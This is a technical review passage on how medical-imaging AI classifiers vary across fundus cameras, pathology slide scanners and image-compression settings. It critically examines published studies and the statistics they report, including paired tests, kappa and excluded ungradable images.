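The same camera can suit one model and not another. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Validating automated eye disease screening AI algorithm in community and in-hospital scenarios*, compared a screening system called AI-100 with a standard ResNet-101 network on four cameras. For diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, AI-100 had an AUC of 0.992 on the Canon images and ResNet-101 had 0.822. However, only four of those images showed the disease, and the interval for ResNet-101 runs from 0.60 to 1. Tang cites this study for a range of 0.818 to 0.978 across cameras in detecting referable retinopathy, but in the study's tables 0.818 is ResNet-101's figure for retinopathy and 0.978 is AI-100's for macular disease.

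The results for macular disease are more reliable because there were 36 to 56 diseased images per camera. AI-100 had AUCs between 0.966 and 0.985, but its sensitivity was 98% on two of the cameras and about 86% on the other two, where specificity was higher. Han and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each camera.

They also photographed 267 eyes of company employees with two cameras on the same day, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison. For the three diseases they tested, the correlation between the scores on the two cameras was 0.74 to 0.92 for AI-100 and 0.23 to 0.30 for ResNet-101. None of the employees had any of the diseases, so these correlations measure how stable the scores are, not how well the models detect disease.

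Specificity for diabetic retinopathy can also vary by camera. In *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, one AI system's specificity for more-than-mild retinopathy was 86% on a Topcon camera, 87% on a Canon, 99% on a Zeiss and 100% on a Crystal Vue. A clinic with the Topcon would send about 14 of every 100 patients without more-than-mild retinopathy for an unnecessary examination, though the paper calls the results consistent. For retinopathy that threatens sight, specificity was at least 98% on all four cameras.

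Foundation models differ from one another too. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal models, found that general-purpose image models mostly outperformed those pretrained on eye images. The difference was largest, at 0.162, on the only dataset of mobile-phone photographs. *FOCUS* notes that this dataset also differs in its patients and labels, so the device may not be the reason. Tang's gaps could still have been smaller, or appeared in other diseases, with a different foundation model.

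The effect of switching to a portable camera, which screening programmes want for places without an eye clinic, also depends on the disease. *Cross-camera Performance of Deep Learning Algorithms to Diagnose Common Ophthalmic Diseases* (2023) compared a desktop Topcon with a portable Optain on 504 patients photographed with both. For referable diabetic retinopathy, sensitivity and specificity were about 98% on each camera, and the algorithm's results on the two cameras agreed well (kappa 0.80). Agreement was much weaker for macular degeneration (0.41) and glaucoma (0.32). The ophthalmologists graded only diabetic retinopathy, so the study can't show which camera's results were wrong when they conflicted on the other two diseases.

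### Patients without a usable photograph

The comparison of the Topcon and the Optain left out 59 photographs of low quality. Such exclusions are common, and they can hide a camera that often produces no usable image, much as the DeepMind system's 96% sensitivity left out the optometry scans it could not read. If a fraction $u$ of diseased patients have no gradable photograph, and the classifier has sensitivity $S$ for the rest, the share of all diseased patients it detects is

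$$(1-u)\times S$$

A classifier with 95% sensitivity on gradable images detects 93% of diseased patients if the camera fails to produce a gradable image for 2% of them, but only 67% if it fails for 30%. A study that excludes ungradable images would report 95% sensitivity in both cases.

Paired studies can also hide this failure. *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had 732 pairs of images from the same two camera models, but only 555 pairs were gradable on both. Before any adaptation, accuracy was 75.9% on the Optain and 77.8% on the Topcon, and the width of the intervals suggests that these figures were calculated from the 555 pairs. If so, the comparison would exclude eyes that the Topcon photographed well and the portable Optain did not, which are exactly the cases in which the Optain does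 worse.

The patients missing from a study's accuracy figures are often the ones who most need screening. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based camera at a hospital in Liberia, without drops to widen the pupil. They excluded 232 adults whose eyes they could not photograph adequately, mostly because of cataracts. Another 159 had no gradable eye, so the accuracy figures left out about a quarter of the 1,589 adults. After the 232 exclusions, 35% of the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes had no gradable eye, compared with 10% of the others.

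The published sensitivity is 10 of 11 referable cases, or 91%, with an interval that starts at 59%. A later clinical examination found another case in a patient whose photographs were ungradable, and including that patient makes the sensitivity 10 of 12. There may be more cases, because only 218 of the 739 people whom the team referred to the eye clinic, for any reason, attended. Sam and colleagues state that their accuracy figures do not describe the whole screening pathway. Referring everyone with an ungradable image is meant to be safe, but it protects only those who can attend a second visit.

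Wider summaries of the evidence have the same gap. *From validation to public health impact* quotes a pooled sensitivity of 94% from 34 real-world studies of retinopathy screening, but only "among gradable images". *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, used images from three cameras, but an ophthalmologist had already judged every image gradable, so the study could not show whether one camera produces ungradable images more often.

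The share of ungradable images also depends on the software. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested the algorithms on photographs of 156 patients from one handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. Sixteen algorithms returned a result for every patient, while one rejected 28%. Sensitivity ranged from 13% to 97%. An algorithm can raise its published accuracy by rejecting difficult images, and one that rejects nothing may return unreliable results on photographs that no specialist could read. To distinguish these two problems, an evaluator has to count the rejected patients for each camera and find out their diagnoses.

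## The same pathology slides scanned on several scanners

The two fundus cameras in Tang's test photographed different patients, so the test could not fully separate the effect of the camera from differences between the patients. This is easier in pathology, where staff can scan the same slide on several scanners. A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue and mounts it on a glass slide, which each scanner photographs at high magnification. The patient, tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same, so any change in a classifier's answer must come from the scan, which includes the optics, the focus, the colour processing and the compression that the scanner's software applies when it saves the file. Every slide goes through every scanner, so unlike at Mount Sinai, the choice of scanner does not help predict the diagnosis.

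### A drop with more than one possible cause

*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues, 2026) is an unpaired study of a network trained to distinguish tissue fixed in formalin, the routine method, from tissue frozen for a quick answer during surgery. Laboratories sometimes mislabel the two. The network takes only a small overview picture of the slide as input, and it was trained on slides scanned on a Leica in Munich.

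| Source of test slides | Scanner | Slides | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Leica GT450 DX | 480 | 0.94 | 89% |
| TCGA, a public collection from many hospitals | Leica AT2 | 8,800 | 0.88 | 81% |
| Augsburg | Philips UFS | 695 | 0.72 | 56% |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH P1000 | 202 | 0.72 | 50% |

Thaeter and colleagues attribute the drop to the scanners, which is plausible, but each change of scanner was also a change of hospital. The hospitals in Augsburg and Regensburg prepare and stain their own tissue, and they may freeze different organs. The overview pictures also differ. The program used the one stored in the file if there was one and otherwise shrank a version of the full scan, so the file format may have contributed to the drop.

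Half of the Regensburg slides were frozen, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. The AUC of 0.72 shows that the network could still rank the slides to some extent, which suggests that the threshold no longer suited the scores, as with the mammography scanners. Rescanning the Regensburg slides on the Munich machine would have shown how much of the drop came from the scanner.

### Comparing two scanners on 200 slides

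Suppose a classifier reads 200 slides, each scanned on scanners A and B:

| | Right on B | Wrong on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on A | 172 | 12 | 184 |
| Wrong on A | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Accuracy is 92% on A and 88% on B, a gap of 4 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 16 slides that the classifier got right on only one scanner. If $b=12$ are right only on A, $c=4$ only on B, and $n=200$, the standard error of the gap is

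$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=0.020$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gap is 4 points, plus or minus 3.9. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the scans as two separate samples would calculate

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{200}+\frac{0.88\times0.12}{200}}=0.030$$

and report plus or minus 5.9 points. Matching the paired precision with different slides on each scanner would take about 457 slides per scanner.

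McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 12 and 4. If the classifier were equally accurate on both scanners, each of the 16 slides would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p=2\sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16}=0.077$$

The paired interval just excludes zero, yet $p$ is above the usual threshold of 0.05. This can happen because the interval relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when only 16 slides differ. The exact test is safer here, and its result doesn't settle whether there is a difference.

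McNemar's test compares only the number of errors on each scanner. If 12 slides had been classified correctly only on scanner A and 12 only on scanner B, $p$ would be 1, even though 24 slides would have received different answers. A study therefore also needs to report the number of changed answers. The test assumes that the slides are independent, which fails when several come from the same patient.

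### How much a second scan changes by itself

Scanning a slide twice on the same machine does not give identical images, because factors such as focus can differ. Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*. MSIntuit rules out microsatellite instability, a genetic fault in some bowel cancers that affects treatment. They scanned slides from 600 patients on a Philips and a Roche Ventana scanner, and set a threshold for each scanner using 30 slides with the fault. The two thresholds were almost identical (0.2005 and 0.2020).

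On the 536 slides that passed the quality checks on both scanners, the tool's AUC was 0.88 with either scanner. Kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.82, which the paper calls almost perfect. Given how often the tool ruled the fault out, a kappa of 0.82 means about 9% of the slides, or roughly 46 patients, received a different answer on the second scanner.

The team also scanned 30 slides eight times each on the Philips scanner, and the kappa among the repeats was again 0.82. Much of the disagreement between the scanners may therefore come from rescanning alone. Without the repeats, an evaluator would have attributed all 46 to the change of scanner. The comparison is rough, because the repeats covered only 30 slides and used a slightly different version of kappa.

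### Prostate biopsies on three scanners

For *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues collected 339 biopsy slides from 185 patients at a hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. They scanned every slide on a Hamamatsu, a Leica and a cheap, compact Grundium. The stain on some older slides had faded, so the team prepared new slides from the stored tissue. Fading can also spoil a paired comparison if years pass between scans of the same slide.

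Three models graded the scans, all trained on 51,247 slide images from Sweden and Norway. The task-specific model learned everything from prostate slides. The other two used the foundation models UNI and Virchow2 with their weights fixed, and learned only how to combine the features into a grade. The ISUP grade runs from 0 (benign) to 5, while the Gleason score is finer and names the two main growth patterns of the cancer. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa between scanners, averaged over the three pairs:

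| Model | ISUP grade | Gleason score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Virchow2 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| UNI | 0.905 | 0.872 |

The paper's abstract reports agreement above 0.90 for every model and scanner pair. That can be true only of the ISUP grades, since two of the Gleason averages are below 0.90.

These kappas also look better than they are, because the measure barely penalises small changes. A jump from benign to grade 5 counts 25 times as much as a one-grade change. The main pathologist classed 164 slides as benign and 175 as cancer. If half of the cancers moved by one ISUP grade on a second scanner, up as often as down, kappa would still be about 0.96. By the same calculation, UNI's 0.905 could result from about 225 one-grade changes or nine jumps from benign to grade 5.

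Muhammad Ali and colleagues report that most slides received the same grade on all three scanners and that most changes were of one grade. If so, one-grade changes alone cannot explain UNI's figure, and at least a few slides probably changed by more than one grade. A hospital would learn more from a count of the changes by size than from kappa.

The study compared the models with pathologists only on the Hamamatsu scans. On those scans, the task-specific model detected 97% of cancers and correctly identified 94.5% of benign slides. Its results agreed closely across scanners, so a large loss of accuracy on the other two is unlikely, but the study did not measure accuracy on them. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation* tests accuracy more directly.

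The model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* outlines tumours. Its mean Dice score stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% on one set of slides scanned on five machines.

The training of the prostate models may explain much of their stability. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes the training plan. The Swedish and Norwegian slides were scanned on several Hamamatsu models, a Leica and a Philips, and the team planned to use repeat scans of the same slide as extra training examples, so the models could learn that a piece of tissue keeps its grade when its appearance changes. The plan excluded the Grundium from training, and its list of training scanners does not include the Leica model used on the Iraqi slides, which makes the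 good agreement on those two scanners more impressive.

### Lung cancer slides on six scanners

For *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners from five manufacturers. They trained classifiers to predict from the image whether the tumour had a mutation in EGFR, a gene normally checked with a laboratory test. They used features from five foundation models, trained the classifiers on 1,144 public slides, and tested them on 224 of the specimens.

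They measured scanner sensitivity with the coefficient of variation. For each specimen $m$, they divided the standard deviation $\sigma_m$ of the classifier's outputs across scanners by the size of their mean $\mu_m$, and then averaged over all $M$ specimens:

$$\text{CoV}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}$$

A value of 0 means identical outputs on every scanner. The table shows the results with and without ScanGen, the team's remedy:

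| Foundation model | CoV without | CoV with | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

ScanGen adds a small network $h$ between the foundation model and the classifier, and trains it with an extra loss. If $x_m^{1}$ and $x_m^{2}$ are the features of specimen $m$ on two scanners, $x_n^{1}$ are those of another specimen on the first scanner, and $d$ is the cosine distance, the loss is

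$$(1-\alpha)\,d\big(h(x_m^{1}),h(x_m^{2})\big)^2+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\;r-d(h(x_m^{1}),h(x_n^{1}))\big)^2$$

The first term pulls together two scans of the same specimen. The second pushes apart different specimens from the same scanner until they are at least $r$ apart. Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same features. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

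The extra loss needed only 54 specimens and no diagnoses for them. Training with it on scans from three types of scanner reduced the CoV across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five types. The worst combinations most often included both Leica models, presumably because their scans are too similar for the network to learn much from the pair. The AUC rose for all five foundation models, but by 0.01 to 0.03, which is little for 224 specimens.

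The CoV does not measure how many patients would receive a different answer. Carloni and colleagues calculated it on logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, where 0 corresponds to 50%. If two scanners give one specimen logits of 0.1 and 0.3, or probabilities of 52% and 57%, the CoV is 0.5. A second specimen with logits of 2 and 4 has a lower CoV of 0.33, although its probabilities are further apart, at 88% and 98%. Specimens near 50% can therefore dominate the average CoV. At a threshold of 50%, neither specimen would change category.

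### Stable features, stable predictions and correct predictions

Many remedies aim to make a foundation model's features the same on every scanner, but making them more similar does not guarantee stable predictions. In the simplest classifier, the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot z$ of the features $z$, so a scanner that shifts the features by $\Delta z$ changes the score by $w\cdot\Delta z$. A small shift in heavily weighted features can therefore change the diagnosis when a larger shift in features with little weight would not.

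Most tests of features need paired scans. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, published a dataset of 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. When they plotted the features of all 2,400 images together, the scanners looked alike because differences between tissues hid those between scanners. The scanners separated clearly once they plotted how each image differed from the Leica AT2 image of the same tissue.

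*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, October 2026) used this dataset to test a correction that needs only one scan of a new slide. The program compares nine regions of the slide with similar tissue from a reference scanner to estimate how the slide's scanner has shifted them. It uses these estimates to predict the shift in the tenth region, then subtracts it. It learned how these shifts are related from paired scans of other slides.

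The correction reduced the distance between features from different scanners by 16% to 39%, depending on the foundation model and whether training had included the scanner. Most of this reduction did not depend on the slide. The program kept more than 90% of the improvement when it used regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner. For one of the two foundation models, a simpler correction that was the same for all slides brought the features closer together.

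Hou and Huang state that smaller distances do not show that the correction preserves predictions. They could not check this on SCORPION because it has no clinical grades. They turned to the Iraqi prostate slides, but at most six patients had tissue suitable for training, fewer than their minimum of ten, so they did not test grading.

Retraining can also make a foundation model's features more stable across scanners but worsen its calibration. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained seven foundation models on matched scans, then tested how often each could find the same piece of tissue among 256 candidates from another scanner, in conditions left out of training. The success rate rose from 75–98%, depending on the model, to over 99% for all seven. Classification mostly improved, but calibration worsened for several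 models.

AUC can remain stable across scanners even when features and predicted probabilities change. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five devices and tested 14 feature-extraction networks. The AUC for tumour grade and other markers stayed largely the same across scanners, but the features and the calibration of the predictions shifted.

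Predictions can be consistent across scanners and still be wrong. Ryu and colleagues trained a model to outline cancer and penalised it when its outline changed after they altered an image's colours and contrast. Without this training, outlines from two scanners had an average Dice score of 85%, and 76% for the worst pair of scanners. With the best version of the training, these rose to 90% and 85%, and accuracy against human outlines improved slightly. When they increased the penalty further, the outlines became more consistent but less accurate. A model that gives the same answer for every image incurs no penalty.

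### Why the prostate and lung results differ

UNI's results look reassuring in the prostate study and worrying in the lung study, partly because the studies used different measures. The prostate study compared final grades, each decided by a majority vote of ten copies of the model, so many small shifts in the scores would have disappeared. The lung study measured the scores themselves, and its CoV magnifies shifts near 50%.

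The tasks also differ. Pathologists can see the growth patterns that determine a prostate grade, whereas the signs of an EGFR mutation are faint enough that four of the five classifiers had AUCs below 0.75. When the signal is weak, the scanner can influence the score more. The prostate models also used images at 1 micrometre per pixel, about a quarter of the scanners' full resolution in each direction, and this downsampling may have removed some differences in sharpness between scanners.

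Training probably matters too. The prostate models learned from about 45 times as many images as the EGFR classifiers, including repeat scans. Such training is not always necessary. MSIntuit learned from Leica scans, yet its scores on Philips and Roche scans had a correlation of 0.98, which Saillard and colleagues credit to a feature network trained to ignore heavy changes to an image's appearance. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used 112 cases of sarcoma and similar tumours on three scanners, and found that the outcome depended on the foundation model. Several lost accuracy when they were trained on Hamamatsu or 3DHISTECH scans and tested on Leica Aperio ones, but TITAN and UNI-v2 maintained their accuracy.

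The two studies are compatible. The prostate results show that a well-trained grading system can give nearly the same grades on three scanners, including at least two scanner models absent from its training. The lung results show that using a foundation model does not guarantee this stability. Even in the prostate study, the two models with fixed foundation features were less consistent across scanners than the task-specific model. A proper comparison of the studies would require the number of lung patients whose predicted mutation status changed at a fixed threshold, which Carloni and colleagues do not give.

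Neither study tested changing the laboratory and the scanner together. The matched scans used in *Contrastive fine-tuning* also covered 13 staining methods.

Muhammad Ali and colleagues used slides from a new laboratory, but their comparison between scanners kept the staining fixed. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the retrained models found the matching tissue over 99% of the time across scanners, but only 88% to 93% across stains. Some of that gap arises because the differently stained slides hold neighbouring slices of tissue, whose cells differ slightly. The rest suggests that staining can affect these models more than the scanner does. Thaeter and colleagues' hospitals may have differed in both.

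## Mammograms and fracture radiographs under heavy compression

A slide scanner's software compresses the file as it makes the image, so comparing scanners cannot separate the effect of compression from that of the optics. Compressing the same images at several settings isolates the effect of compression, but in radiology the results of such tests seem to conflict. A mammogram classifier did as well on files compressed 1,000-fold as on the originals, while a wrist fracture classifier missed twice as many fractures at a medium JPEG setting.

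### A mammogram classifier at 1,000 to 1

*Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2021) was, as far as the research team knew, the first study of how image compression affects deep learning in radiology. It used mammograms from 9,111 people at South Korea's National Cancer Center, about 1,750 of whom had cancer. The team compressed the images with JPEG 2000 at ten ratios from 15:1 to 11,000:1. At two bytes per pixel, the largest images occupy 27 megabytes uncompressed, 27 kilobytes at 1,000:1 and less than 3 kilobytes at 10,000:1.

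Jo and colleagues trained a separate small network for each ratio and one for the uncompressed images, then tested every network at every ratio. The table shows part of the resulting grid of AUCs:

| Training images | Tested uncompressed | Tested at 1,000:1 | Tested at 5,000:1 | Tested at 10,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
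| 5,000:1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10,000:1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The network trained on uncompressed images kept an AUC of 0.87 at every compression ratio up to 1,000:1. Its AUC was 0.84 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.87) at 5,000:1 and 0.73 (0.69 to 0.76) at 10,000:1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, fell further, from 0.75 to 0.68 at 5,000:1 and 0.40 at 10,000:1.

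### Detail that the network never saw

These results don't justify storing mammograms at 1,000:1. After compressing each image, Jo and colleagues shrank it to 30% of its original size. JPEG 2000 codes an image scale by scale, and at high ratios it discards mostly the finest detail, much of which the shrinking would have removed anyway. If 30% refers to the width and height, the network received only 9% of the pixels, so 1,000:1 for the full image corresponds to about 90:1 for the network's input.

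Shrinking the images matters most for fine calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be the only visible sign of an early cancer. On a Hologic machine with 70-micrometre pixels, a deposit 0.2 millimetres across spans about three pixels before shrinking and less than one afterwards, while a tumour 2 centimetres across still spans about 86 pixels. About 35% of the cancers in the study were stage T2, between 2 and 5 centimetres across.

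The study does not report AUC by type of lesion, so a failure on calcifications could also disappear in the average. Suppose that 5% of the cancers show only as fine calcifications, and that compression reduces the AUC on these from 0.87 to 0.50. If the other cancers are unaffected, the overall AUC is

$$0.95\times 0.87+0.05\times 0.50=0.85$$

This is still within the interval around the original figure (0.85 to 0.89).

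An AUC of 0.87 is also modest compared with the 0.92 to 0.98 reached by the commercial systems described earlier, though those were tested on other patients. If a network makes little use of fine detail, removing that detail through compression will have little effect on its accuracy. Some of this network's accuracy may have come from breast density rather than lesions. Among patients with cancer, 43% were under 50, compared with 22% of those with normal mammograms. Younger breasts tend to be denser, and overall density remains visible at very high compression ratios.

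More recent work confirms that shrinking images harms the detection of small lesions most. Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained 18 programs to draw boxes around masses in mammograms, using images of six sizes from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels. They scored the boxes with mAP50, which combines precision and sensitivity and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the radiologist's box by at least half. The median score rose between the smallest and largest images by 0.074 for small masses (from 0.367 to 0.441), 0.007 for medium ones and 0.032 for large ones. The median for all masses rose by only 0.034.

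Buyukdemirci and Saritas dropped every combination of program and image size that scored below 0.60, so the medians cover slightly different sets of programs and the comparison is not perfectly controlled. They also tested only masses. Calcifications are usually much smaller, so shrinking the images probably affects them more.

Compression could also shift the scores, as a change of mammography scanner can, without changing the AUC. Jo and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, or the number of patients whose result changed. Even if this classifier performed just as well on compressed images, radiologists and future software that use a hospital's archive may need the discarded detail.

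### Compression limits for human readers

Radiology societies have set much lower limits for images that people will read. The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) collects these maximum ratios:

| Type of radiograph | UK | Germany | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 20 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Skeleton | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
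| Chest | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The Korean paper swaps the British and German figures for mammography. A ratio of 1,000:1 is 40 times the highest mammography limit. The German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Data compression of X-ray images* (2011) confirms the German figure of 15 but excludes screening mammograms for legal reasons. In the United States, according to the American College of Radiology, the Food and Drug Administration requires clinics to use lossless files for the final reading and storage of mammograms.

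*Acceptable compression ratio of full-field digital mammography using JPEG 2000* (2011) found no significant difference between control images and images compressed at 60:1. It found differences in 9 of 80 images at 80:1 and in 29 of 80 at 100:1. Even for human readers, limits based on visible differences can be stricter than diagnosis requires. The European Society of Radiology cites evidence that, for some tasks, radiologists remain equally accurate on images that compression has obviously degraded.

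None of these limits shows what is safe for a classifier. The Canadian limits come from a study with 100 readers and explicitly exclude computer-aided diagnosis, according to the review *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications*. Early evidence on detection software was mixed. The European Society of Radiology warned that compression could have a "significant influence" on the software's results. The German Commission on Radiological Protection cites studies in which software for finding lung nodules tolerated 48:1 compression of CT scans, six times the German limit, with no change in the measured nodule volumes, but it calls these results controversial.

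A single quality score for the whole image can hide damage to a lesion, so the European Society of Radiology recommends also measuring quality in the regions of interest and at each resolution used for diagnosis.

### A small fracture under JPEG, blur and noise

The scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist, and a fracture in it may appear only as a faint line. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, tested a scaphoid classifier on 640 radiographs, 46% of which showed a fracture. They cropped each image to the scaphoid and resized it to 240 by 240 pixels before applying JPEG. The mammogram study used the opposite order. In the scaphoid study, therefore, no later shrinking averaged out the compression damage.

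The table shows the paper's results for all five JPEG strengths (a higher number means more loss) and three other kinds of damage. The error counts follow from the precision and recall the paper reports.

| Change to the image | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| JPEG strength 10 | 44.5 | 91.4% | 34 | 21 |
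| JPEG strength 30 | 40.8 | 89.2% | 46 | 23 |
| JPEG strength 50 | 38.7 | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG strength 70 | 36.7 | 86.1% | 54 | 35 |
| JPEG strength 90 | 32.6 | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Blur (σ = 2 pixels) | 37.2 | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Grey noise (SD 4) | 36.1 | 84.2% | 36 | 65 |
| Whole radiograph shrunk to 1,000 pixels wide | 32.3 | 86.7% | 38 | 47 |

Accuracy falls steadily as JPEG strength rises, but the type of error changes. Up to strength 70, the classifier misses more fractures and raises only a few more false alarms. At strength 90, the strongest compression, sensitivity is 91%, the same as on the clean images, but there are five times as many false alarms. Testing only the clean images and strength 90 would therefore miss the drop in sensitivity to 82% in between. Lin and colleagues do not report AUC, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy a new threshold would recover.

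The classifier may be more likely to report a fracture when the outline of the bone is no longer sharp. Blur produced almost the same errors as compression at strength 90 without creating any blocks, so the false alarms may not come from block edges that look like fracture lines.

The paper's text gives JPEG accuracies of 90% at strength 70 and over 81% at strength 90, but its table gives 86.1% and 76.6%. The text also wrongly describes these settings as 70% and 90% reductions in file size. Without the actual compression ratios, the results cannot be compared with the 10:1 limit for skeletal radiographs in Britain and Germany.

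Lin and colleagues sorted 18,560 degraded images into 25 groups by SSIM and found that the classifier's accuracy rose almost linearly with both PSNR and SSIM. They conclude that the two measures reliably predict its performance, but each group mixed several kinds of damage, and the measures don't reliably predict accuracy from one kind to another. Blur with σ = 2 and JPEG at strength 70 have nearly the same PSNR and SSIM (0.92 and 0.91), but accuracy is 76% with blur and 86% with JPEG. A hospital that used PSNR to approve a new image format could therefore accept one that blurs fractures.

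Lower resolution also reduced accuracy. The original radiographs were 1,000 to 1,600 pixels wide. Shrinking them to 1,000 pixels before cropping lowered accuracy to 86.7%, and shrinking them to 400 pixels lowered it to 71.9%. The scaphoid occupies a small part of a wrist radiograph, so few pixels remain to show a fracture. Screenshots, which doctors sometimes share when they cannot get the original file, gave accuracies between 78% and 86%.

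### Shrinking an image before compressing it

A rural clinic with a slow connection may want to send the smallest possible file to a classifier in the cloud. In *Image Downsizing and Compression Impacts on AI-based Medical Image Classification*, Hung, da Silva and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to shrink the file, using a network that sorts chest radiographs into normal, pneumonia and Covid-19. The network was 93.6% accurate on the 1,761 original test images.

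When the team compressed the full-size images with JPEG at an average ratio of 28:1, the network tended to misclassify them as Covid-19. When they first shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, the network's input size, accuracy stayed close to the original at 39:1 with JPEG and at 46:1 with JPEG 2000.

The reason is probably that JPEG had to compress the shrunken images much less. The paper's example radiograph measures 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so shrinking it to 256 by 256 already reduces the data 16-fold. JPEG then has to compress the small image by only about 2.4:1 to reach 39:1 overall. At full size and 28:1, JPEG has about 18 bits for each 64-pixel block of an 8-bit greyscale image, which is enough for little beyond the block's average brightness. Shrinking the image to 256 pixels afterwards cannot restore the lost detail.

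Shrinking an image after compression protects a classifier only if the encoder has kept the coarse detail that the network uses. JPEG 2000 kept that detail in the mammograms at 1,000:1, partly because they were large, with up to 13 times as many pixels as the example radiograph. JPEG did not keep it in the chest radiographs at 28:1, which is within the Canadian limit of 30:1 for human readers. That limit is not strictly comparable, because at the same ratio a radiograph with 12 or 16 bits per pixel keeps more data than an 8-bit one.

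The drift towards Covid-19 may have a second cause. The Covid-19 training images came from a collection assembled partly from public repositories, while a second collection came from a pneumonia competition. If the Covid-19 images had already lost more detail to compression, the network could have learned to treat compression damage as a sign of the disease, much as the hip fracture model may have used the scanner. Hung and colleagues did not test this, though they mention that their "original" test images were already slightly compressed.

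Shrinking the images first did not help a second network, which classified brain tumours on MRI with 95.5% accuracy on the original images. Hung and colleagues suggest that earlier compression of the data may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that brain MRI slices are often only about 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves little to shrink.

Even where shrinking works, a clinic that sends a 256-pixel copy to the classifier has to keep the full image for the radiologist and repeat the test if the supplier introduces a network with a larger input.

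### Training on compressed images

Training a network on compressed images can make it more accurate on them. In the Korean data, the network trained at 5,000:1 had an AUC of 0.87 on images at that ratio, compared with 0.84 for the network trained on uncompressed images. It also did no worse on uncompressed images. The original drop at 5,000:1 therefore came from the mismatch between training and test images, and the compressed files still contained the information this small network needed.

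Training on images compressed at 10,000:1 raised the AUC at that ratio from 0.73 to 0.81, recovering only 0.08 of the 0.14 lost. The remaining 0.06 probably reflects information that the compressed files no longer contained. The same network had an AUC of only 0.82 on uncompressed images, because its training images lacked fine detail and it had not learned to use it.

To avoid that, a developer can train on images compressed at a mixture of ratios. Jo and colleagues found that a network trained on images ranging from uncompressed to compressed at 11,000:1 did better at the two highest ratios than one trained only on uncompressed images. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. The extra copies make the training set larger and training slower.

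The network trained on uncompressed images lost no performance up to 1,000:1, so the benefit appeared only at ratios that no radiology society would accept. Augmentation might help more with a faint target such as a scaphoid fracture, where moderate JPEG compression already reduces performance. Lin and colleagues recommend training with blur, noise and contrast changes but report no results for it.

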